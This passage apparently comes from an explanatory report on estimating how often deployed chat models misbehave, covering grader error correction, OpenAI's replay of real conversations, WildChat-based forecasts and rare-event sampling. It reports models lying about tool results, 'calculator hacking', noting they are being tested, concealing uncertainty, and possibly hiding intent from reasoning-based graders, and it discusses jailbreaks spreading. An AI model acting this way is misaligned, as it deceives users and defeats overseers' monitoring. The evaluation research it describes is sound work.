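The correction gives (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. To estimate the grader's two error rates, people and the grader must both label the same calibration set. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations with a fairly poor grader, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the interval from raw grades almost never did.

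These simulations covered rates from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. At a true rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the grader's false-alarm rate, as it was when the same calculation estimated the share of harmful traffic for reweighting. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the developer believes it is 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.21%, about double the true rate.

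Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 points takes about 150,000 human-labelled acceptable responses. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, people who labelled 150,000 random responses instead would find about 150 failures, and the developer would hardly need the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader is better than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. At the same 0.1% rate, their formula requires a grader that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable responses to be right at least 99.9% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons met the requirement even at rates near 50%, where it is loosest, though one met it on an easier benchmark.

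Lee and colleagues also assume that the grader misses failures and wrongly flags acceptable responses at the same rates in the calibration set as in the test set. The share of failures can differ between the sets, which makes the correction more robust than several alternatives. But suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses to evaluation prompts and only 0.1% of those in traffic, because answers to everyday questions, such as one about pasta, rarely look dangerous. It would flag 0.19% of the traffic, and a correction based on the evaluation set would give a negative failure rate. The developer needs labels from deployment to estimate the rate correctly.

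*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's error rates can change even when the questions stay the same. It measures a grader's quality by J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate in the formula above, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the assumed rates, by a factor of 11 when J is 0.09. Reusing one model's calibration for the other produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A developer who calibrates a grader on the last release and applies it to the next one takes the same risk.

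A grader that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for customer-facing agents that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, which leaves the correction nothing to scale up. The paper concludes that when a grader is this weak, a flagging rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true failure rate.

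Human review of flagged responses from deployment would solve part of the problem. In the running example, about 8% of the flags are real failures. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen flags would measure that share to within two percentage points. It would also put the rate of detected failures at 0.09%, give or take 0.02 percentage points, without any assumption about false alarms. Missed failures would still be hard to count because they make up only about one in 10,000 unflagged responses.

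Landesberg and Narayan likewise recommend collecting some trusted labels in every new setting to check whether the grader's calibration still holds. If it doesn't, the developer should recalibrate or decline to report a rate. In their experiment, the check correctly rejected a deliberately unhelpful version of the chatbot, but they measured average quality, not failures that occur once in 1,000 responses.

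### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI avoids the need for weights by testing a new model on recent traffic. Researchers sample messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, delete everything after each sampled message and let the new model write the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

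The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. It left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The similar rates for real and simulated traffic support the assumption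 that a model behaves in the replay as it would in use, at least if it responds to such clues.

The team compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were ties, because every model had a 0% failure rate on the extremism prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

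The team also tried to convert Challenging Prompts scores into deployment rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of three earlier models' test scores and production rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. For help with non-violent crime, the model had no failures on the test and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. For harassment, the line's prediction of 47.6 was closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. The simulation did better in six of nine categories.

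No single conversion factor would have worked for both categories. In testing, GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual content prompts. Its test failure rate was more than 1,200 times its production rate for violence, but only about 60 times for sexual content. A developer who divided both test failure rates by the same number would be wrong by a factor of at least four or five in one of the two categories.

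### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that gets their rough order right will score well.

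One such method is to assume that failure rates stay the same from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

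| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reasoning aloud that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been valuable, since the rate tripled and the last release's figure did not indicate the increase. But a developer does not know in advance which rates will change, and the forecasts are not a reliable guide. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half and calculator hacking by more than 80%, but both rose.

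Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model. But a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, showed that the audit would have found it before release. This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how the audit would handle a subtle one.

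The team also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the production results. It later corrected two errors in the comparison, both of which had favoured the simulation.

A forecast that matches the outcome doesn't show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produced both numbers. If it misses 80% of a certain kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders beforehand, but many of them look for evidence of intent in the model's written reasoning. If a model stopped writing down its intentions, both measured rates could fall without any improvement in its behavior.

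### The environment mattered more than the prompts

Forecasts can be wrong because users send the new model different messages than they sent the old one, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. The team separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had with GPT-5.4. Those prompts come from the model's own deployment, so any gap between the replay and real traffic must come from the simulated environment. The gap between replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 conversations and on its own measures the effect of the prompts.

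The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in simulation and the software used in production, and has since fixed that difference. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so a small difference in the setup could change its rate.

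Any method that works only on the prompts, including gradient reversal and importance weighting, would not have corrected an error caused by a tool that behaved differently in the test. OpenAI's prompts came from the same product a few months earlier, so they were already close to the target. Curated evaluation prompts differ from it much more, as the Challenging Prompts scores show, so the result does not mean that prompts matter little in general.

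The deployment rate being forecast changes over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations rather than those from a longer period.

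Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. An agent might edit a repository, query a database and message a colleague. The developer cannot easily restore all of this to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, the team gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

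The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. A second model, acting as judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. They had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice a difference.

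OpenAI has kept using the method. A section of the GPT-5.6 system card uses it to forecast changes in disallowed content, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits.

### A version for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators do not have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to rank models with similar rates.

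*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An evaluator could use such predictions to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand responses from one that happens once in a million, but not to check whether a company had halved a failure rate. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations were collected.

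Evaluators outside the company usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A model's doubts are hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

The public data are weakest on tasks that involve tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most related to agents. The exact factor is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, since the old conversations contain few situations in which a model could lie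 about a tool.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up.

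### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Replaying conversations can only reveal failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that handles a billion messages a day would fail 5,000 times a day. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

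Statistical methods can help when the rare event is the model's response to a known prompt. Importance sampling draws responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weights them down by how much more common they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most prompts, 1,000 samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no second distribution. It starts many responses with the original model, pauses at intervals, and uses the model's internal activations to estimate which unfinished responses are most likely to end in the rare event. It then spends more of the remaining samples on those.

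Both methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, but the developer still has to know how often users send that prompt. When the prompts are rare, the developer can replay more of the risky-looking conversations and then give those conversations less weight in the results to compensate, as the OpenAI team suggests. These weights are more reliable than those from a domain classifier because the developer chose the sampling rates and knows them exactly. But the sample can still include only kinds of conversation that have already happened.

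Attackers create new kinds of input, and past traffic can't be used to predict when one will become common. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and one message in 100,000 uses it. It causes failures in 0.0005% of traffic, which a simulation could easily miss. If somebody then posts it on a popular forum and its use rises to one message in 1,000, the failure rate from this attack alone rises to 0.05%, although the model has not changed.

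A deliberately unrepresentative test is more useful than a representative one for rare failures and new attacks. A red team that spends a week looking for a working jailbreak learns whether one exists and how hard it is to find, which matters more than how often it appeared in last month's messages. OpenAI accordingly describes its simulation as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks.
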